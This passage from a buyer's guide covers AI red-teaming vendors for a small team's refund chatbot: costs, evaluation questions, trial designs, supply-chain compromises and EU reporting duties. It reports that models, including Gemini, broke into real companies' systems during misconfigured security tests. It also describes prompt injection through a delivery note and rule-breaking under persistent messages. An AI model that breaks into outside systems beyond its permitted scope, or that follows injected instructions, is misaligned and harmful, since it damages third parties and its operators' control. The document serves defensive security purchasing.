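Commercial vendors offer free samples too. Enkrypt AI's Explore plan starts with a tenth of the credits needed for a full assessment, so it only suits spot checks. Anaconda's AI SafetyCheck includes a limited number of free tests of chatbots, MCP servers and skills. The example team could use either to see how useful the vendor's reports are before paying.

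Public bodies mostly offer free tools, notices and general advice. These include Inspect, CISA's catalogue and the UK National Cyber Security Centre's Early Warning service, which alerts UK organisations to signs of attacks on their networks. They can replace paid threat alerts for a small company, but they don't include hands-on testing of its own systems, such as three days of attempts to trick its refund agent.

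### What the example team would save

Suppose the team hires consultants for both yearly exercises. It no longer spends 96 hours on them, but each assessment takes 12 hours of its time: three to agree on the scope and write down the rules, three to prepare the test copy and access, two to answer questions, and four to read the report and repeat the findings. The yearly saving is therefore 72 hours:

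96 − (2 × 12) = 72

The shortfall drops from 81 hours to 9. If the team has also halved its notices, a 23.5-hour shortfall becomes a 48.5-hour surplus.

This calculation leaves out repairs. In the team's own three-day exercise, two people spend the last half-day fixing weaknesses and writing tests, which takes 16 hours a year. Consultants normally leave that work to the customer. If it takes as long as before, hiring them saves only 56 hours. The team is then 25 hours short, or has 32.5 hours to spare if it has halved its notices.

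The other services would save less:

| Service | Team's own work it could replace in a year | Work it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert assessments | 96 hours | 24 hours, plus repairs |
| Testing platform | Up to 36 hours of finding techniques and drafting attacks | Setup and reading findings |
| Runtime filter | None | Checking blocked emails |
| Managed patching | Up to 48 hours of updating and testing | Submitting flaws and deploying fixes |
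| Bounty or contest | None that the team can count on | Checking reports and paying rewards |

Managed patching would save the estimated 48 hours a year if the vendor took over two of the three hours of work on each urgent patch. The vendor would also have to meet the team's target of one working day for the most urgent flaws. A platform would save the estimated 36 hours a year if its new techniques suited the refund agent. At $1,788 a year, the platform would cost about $50 for each hour saved, before any extra credits.

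Expert assessments cost far more per hour saved. At £19,200 a year for 72 hours saved, they cost £267 an hour. If an engineer's time costs the company £60 an hour, the same 72 hours of internal work would cost £4,320. The assessments are therefore worth their price only if the consultants find serious weaknesses that the team would have missed, or if the company can't reasonably free its engineers to do the work.

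The team could also buy one assessment a year and run the other exercise itself. This would cost £9,600 and save 36 hours, enough to cover the 23.5-hour shortfall and leave 12.5 hours for repairs. The engineers would stay in practice and could compare the consultants' findings with their own.

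## Choosing, testing and supervising a vendor

An assessment or a platform subscription is only worth buying if the vendor can find weaknesses in the example team's refund agent. The team can rule out unsuitable vendors with a few questions, then try the most promising one on a copy of the team's product. The team also has to guard against damage the vendor might cause, because the vendor will hold access keys and run attacks on the team's behalf.

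### Questions that expose weak claims

Buyers can start from OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, published in February 2026. Warning signs listed in Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* include stock jailbreaks that the vendor presents as its own work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that examine the model's text but ignore its tool calls.

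Five questions cover most of what the example team needs to know:

| Question | Useful answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did you adapt the attacks to our product? | Examples that use our refund rules and tools | The same attacks for every customer |
| How many distinct techniques did you try? | Attempts and successes for each technique | A total number of prompts |
| Who judged whether an attack succeeded? | Tool logs, a judge with known error rates, and a person who confirms serious findings | A risk score with no explanation |
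| How soon do new techniques enter your tests? | Dates for recent additions | "Continuously updated" |
| What did you not test? | A list of untested paths, tools and languages | "Nothing" |

The team can check the fourth answer against its own records. The engineer picks three techniques from the monthly routine, notes when each became public, and asks the vendor when it added each one. If the delays are 10, 25 and 70 days, the median is 25 days, slightly shorter than the delay for a team that adds techniques once a month. A vendor with a median of 90 days would make the team's tests less current.

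To check the third answer, the team can ask for a sample report with the customer's name removed. OWASP advises that findings include the steps to reproduce an attack and how often it worked. An engineer can't tell what to fix from a report that only gives a score of 7 out of 10.

The last question matters because the choice of tools limits what a test can find. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires testers to break in. Lockpicks help the testers test the building, but may arouse suspicion if the testers also try to talk their way past employees. If the tests don't match the bank's real priorities, the bank may overestimate its security.

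The German testing firm usd criticises OWASP's criteria in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026). It objects to dividing products into simple and advanced systems, since a chatbot that seems simple may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. It also finds the guide too favourable to automated tools and too narrowly focused on AI. usd benefits from this view because it sells manual tests of whole systems, but the flaws in video software and refund rules described earlier support the criticism. The example team should apply the criteria for advanced systems, because its support chatbot can pay out money.

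Before sending any data, the team should ask how long the vendor keeps prompts and replies, who can read them, and whether the vendor passes them to a model provider.

### A two-day trial

The trial uses a copy of the product in which an engineer has planted ten weaknesses:

| Kind | Planted weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Refund rules | Partial refunds can exceed the price; the agent believes a false delivery date; someone other than the buyer can get a refund; a payment timeout causes a second refund |
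| Access | The document search returns another customer's emails; the lookup function returns any order; the reply function can write to any address |
| Model behaviour | The agent follows instructions in a delivery note; the agent breaks a rule after several persistent messages |
| Ordinary software | The attachment library has a published flaw |

On the first morning, the engineer plants the weaknesses and confirms that each one works, since the team might otherwise blame the vendor for missing a weakness that didn't exist. In the afternoon, the engineer connects the vendor's platform and starts the test, which runs overnight. The vendor receives the page of refund rules but not the list of weaknesses. The team's own scanner attacks a second, identical copy.

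On the second morning, the engineer reads the findings and tries to reproduce them. The afternoon is for counting the results, asking the vendor about the weaknesses it missed, and revoking its access. The results might look like this:

| Invented result | Own scanner | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses found, out of ten | 4 | 7 |
| Refund-rule weaknesses found, out of four | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms | 12 | 45 |
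| Hours spent reading and reproducing findings | 2 | 5 |

The vendor found three more weaknesses, but this required three more hours of reading. It did no better on the refund rules, where the team could lose the most money. In this case the platform might replace some of the monthly work on new techniques, but not an exercise by people who understand the rules.

Ten weaknesses are too few to rank similar vendors. If two vendors each had a 65% chance of finding each weakness, independently, their totals would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The trial is better at exposing very poor tools, because a tool that finds half of such weaknesses on average would find two or fewer only about 5% of the time.

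The team can test consultants during the paid assessment, since they are unlikely to work for two days without pay. The engineer plants five weaknesses in the test copy and tells the consultants that some weaknesses are planted, but not which ones. Suppose the consultants find three of the five, plus nine real weaknesses. If real and planted weaknesses are equally hard to find, the product had about 15 real ones (9 ÷ 0.6), and the consultants missed about six.

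This estimate is very rough because it relies on only five planted weaknesses. It is probably also too low, because engineers tend to plant the kinds of weakness they can already imagine. It still gives the buyer some evidence of what a report left out.

The platform trial takes one engineer 16 hours. If the team halves its notices and buys one assessment a year, it has only 12.5 hours to spare, so it should skip the trial unless it seriously intends to buy a platform.

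### Testing a filter

To test a filter, the team also needs ordinary customer messages. The release suite already contains some, and the engineer should add difficult but harmless ones, such as angry complaints, pasted error messages and "please ignore my previous email".

Even a low false-alarm rate matters in a busy product. At 10,000 legitimate messages a day, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate blocks 100 of them:

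10,000 × 0.01 = 100

Checking 100 false alarms a day, at a minute each, would take 608 hours a year, far more than the example team's whole security budget. If ten attacks arrive on the same day and the filter stops nine, only 9 of the 109 blocked messages are attacks. A reviewer who sees mostly harmless messages may start releasing them without reading them, as many people did with approval prompts. A support agent that receives 100 emails a day would have about one false alarm a day, which is manageable.

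By the same calculation as for clean scans, the team needs about 3,000 ordinary messages without a false alarm to show that the rate is below roughly 0.1%.

The team can collect that many by running the filter on live emails, set to record what it would have blocked but let everything through. At 100 emails a day, this takes a month. But it exposes real customer data to the filter, so the team should do it only if the filter runs on its own servers or the contract allows it.

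### The Irregular incidents

Vendors can also cause harm while testing. In 2026, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google confirmed that their models had broken into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests involving the evaluation firm Irregular.

A Meta spokesperson told CNN's Hadas Gold that "a misconfiguration by Irregular", Meta's supplier, had accidentally given a model access to the internet, as quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Irregular stressed that the incident was neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack, and that it had no "current open issues", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

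In May, Google's model Gemini had the task of obtaining information from a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. Gemini had internet access that it shouldn't have had, and it entered systems at three real companies. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that, according to Google, Gemini stopped each time once it identified the systems as real. Google saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly because they had caused no harm, and it changed its testing process with Irregular.

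Irregular told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That was about two months after Google's incidents, but it isn't clear when Irregular discovered them.

The developers' statements explain the cause but not who was responsible. Irregular made the configuration error, but the developers had commissioned the tests and supplied the models. Which of them configured the network matters little to a company whose systems a model has entered. Because four developers relied on the same firm, its mistake affected all of them.

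A small team's vendor may well use an AI agent to attack the product, though it probably won't be testing models for their hacking ability. If the test copy can send real emails or reach the delivery company's website, the agent could affect people who never agreed to the test.

### The Trivy and LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026, attackers used Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source tool for checking software for known flaws, to steal credentials. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when the attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system and took an access token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, so the attackers kept their access.

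On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for the component that runs Trivy in build pipelines, so pipelines that requested an old, trusted version received the attackers' code instead. That code stole passwords and access keys before the normal scan ran. The scan then finished as usual, so users had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

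One victim was LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to many model providers. Its build pipeline ran the Trivy scanner without pinning the version. Two LiteLLM executives believe the malicious scanner stole the company's credentials for publishing releases (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The scanner could read them because every step of the pipeline shared one environment. On 24 March, the attackers published two LiteLLM versions that stole credentials from anyone who installed them.

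Dholakia and Jaff say these versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the registry that distributes Python packages, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more convincing because even at the top of LiteLLM's normal range of 15 to 20 million installations a week, 40 minutes would produce only about 80,000 downloads.

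The stolen credentials led to further breaches. The European Commission received a malicious copy of Trivy through its normal updates, according to CERT-EU (2026), the EU institutions' cybersecurity service. Attackers obtained one of the Commission's cloud keys on 19 March, and the first alerts came five days later. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names and email addresses. Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, also confirmed a breach, which Fortune (2026) links to the LiteLLM attack.

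Aqua Security found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products. It builds them separately and adds changes from the open-source version later, after a security review. A paid product can therefore be safer than a free one, although this evidence comes from the seller. Buyers should ask how a vendor separates its own releases from the open-source tools it uses.

### Precautions before a vendor connects

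The vendor should attack a test copy that uses invented customers and the dummy payment system, never the live product or real customer emails. The copy should block outgoing connections except those to the model provider and the vendor. Test emails should use addresses at a domain reserved for examples, such as example.com, because an invented company name may belong to a real business.

The vendor also needs its own credentials, which should work only on the test copy and expire when the test ends. The key for the hosted model should have a spending limit. The engineer should keep a list of every credential the vendor receives, since attackers kept their access when the Trivy team didn't fully replace its credentials. If a tool turns out to be malicious, the team should replace every credential the tool could read, even if nobody has misused one yet. NopalCyber (2026), a security company,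 cites an FBI warning from July that attackers are likely to use the stolen credentials well after the original break-in.

Any scanner in the build pipeline should run in a separate environment, without the keys for publishing releases or reaching the live product. The team should also pin the scanner's version. For Python packages, PyPI recommends a lockfile with checksums, which reveal whether a file has changed. For components that run in GitHub's build system, Aqua Security recommends pinning the full commit hash, a fingerprint of the exact code, because an attacker can point a version label at different code.

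PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM versions but not the redirected Trivy labels, because most of them belonged to older releases. The team therefore needs pinned hashes as well as the one-week wait it already uses for routine updates. Dependabot and Renovate skip the waiting period for security fixes by default, so the team has to change that setting if it wants an engineer to review urgent fixes first.

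The team and the vendor should agree on how to stop a test. Each side names someone who will answer the phone while attacks are running, and either person can end the test without giving a reason. The team should also be able to cut off the vendor's access without the vendor's help, by revoking the keys and shutting down the test copy. It should try this once before the first attack, which takes a few minutes. After an emergency stop, both sides keep the logs and resume the test only when they understand the cause.

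### Duties that stay with the product's maker

A team that pays a vendor to look for weaknesses is still responsible for its product. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act sets strict deadlines for part of this responsibility.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out three stages:

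- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days after a fix for an exploited vulnerability becomes available, or within a month for a severe incident.

Most of the Act's other obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The reporting duties also cover products that were already on the market.

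Small and micro businesses must report too, but regulators can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline, as the news site TechInformed explains. A company with only the example team's six engineers would normally qualify. The exception doesn't cover the later reports, and fines for breaking the reporting rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the security company Bright Defense in *EU Cyber Resilience Act Starts 2026 Reporting Countdown*.

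The example team will find it harder to tell whether the Act covers its product. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* briefing explains that the Act applies to software and hardware on the EU market that connects to a device or network. The Act also covers remote processing that such a product needs to work. A support agent shipped as part of the company's mobile app is therefore probably covered, but one that runs on the company's own servers and only answers emails may not be.

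In a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, one in five respondents didn't know whether the Act applied to them, TechTarget reports. The European Commission published non-binding guidance in July 2026, with 67 examples and particular attention to small firms, according to Open Source Solutions. The example team should read the relevant examples and then get legal advice, including on whether an exploited prompt injection counts as a vulnerability.

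A weakness that a consultant finds in the test copy doesn't trigger a report by itself, because no attacker has exploited it. If the vendor's monitoring shows that attackers are using the weakness to obtain real refunds, the team may have only 24 hours to send the first warning. An email to an inbox that an engineer reads once a week would be too slow, so the contract should require the vendor to phone the team within a few hours of finding evidence of a real attack.

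### Contract terms

If a vendor's mistake causes a loss, the vendor may cover only a small part of it, because standard contracts often limit liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a limit, a vendor charging $1,788 a year would pay at most 3.7% of the $48,000 loss calculated earlier for an agent with no refund limits. The limits in the refund function therefore protect the team much better than the contract does.

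A small customer may not be able to change a platform's standard terms, but consultants are often more flexible. The team can ask the vendor for a higher liability limit for leaked data and damage to outside systems, and for proof that its insurance covers both.

The team should also ask for a **retest after fixes**, included in the price. The consultants repeat each successful attack, then try rewordings that use the same technique. The contract should state the number of attempts. Ten would prove little, and 300 is a better minimum for an attack that causes a refund. The right to a retest should last at least 60 days so that the team has enough time to make the repairs.

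**Notice of a change of owner** matters because testing companies change hands often, as the recent acquisitions show. The vendor should tell customers as soon as a sale becomes public and say whether prices, data storage or the people doing the work will change. Customers should then have 90 days to leave with a refund for any unused months, because otherwise they may learn of a price rise but be unable to avoid it.

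The team also needs to **export its tests and findings** in a format that other tools can read. Each finding should include the same details the team records in its own exercises. A vendor may refuse to hand over its whole attack collection, which is a large part of what it sells. A reasonable compromise is for the team to keep every test it wrote and every attack that succeeded against its product. The team should try the export during the trial, because an engineer can't rebuild the tests if the export is only a PDF summary.

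After signing, the team should keep checking the vendor's work. Every three months, an engineer can plant a new weakness in the test copy, based on a recently published technique, and count the days until the platform reports it. At three hours each time, this takes 12 hours a year, a third of the 36 hours that a platform might save. If the platform misses two planted weaknesses in a row and the vendor can't explain why, the team should consider not renewing the contract.
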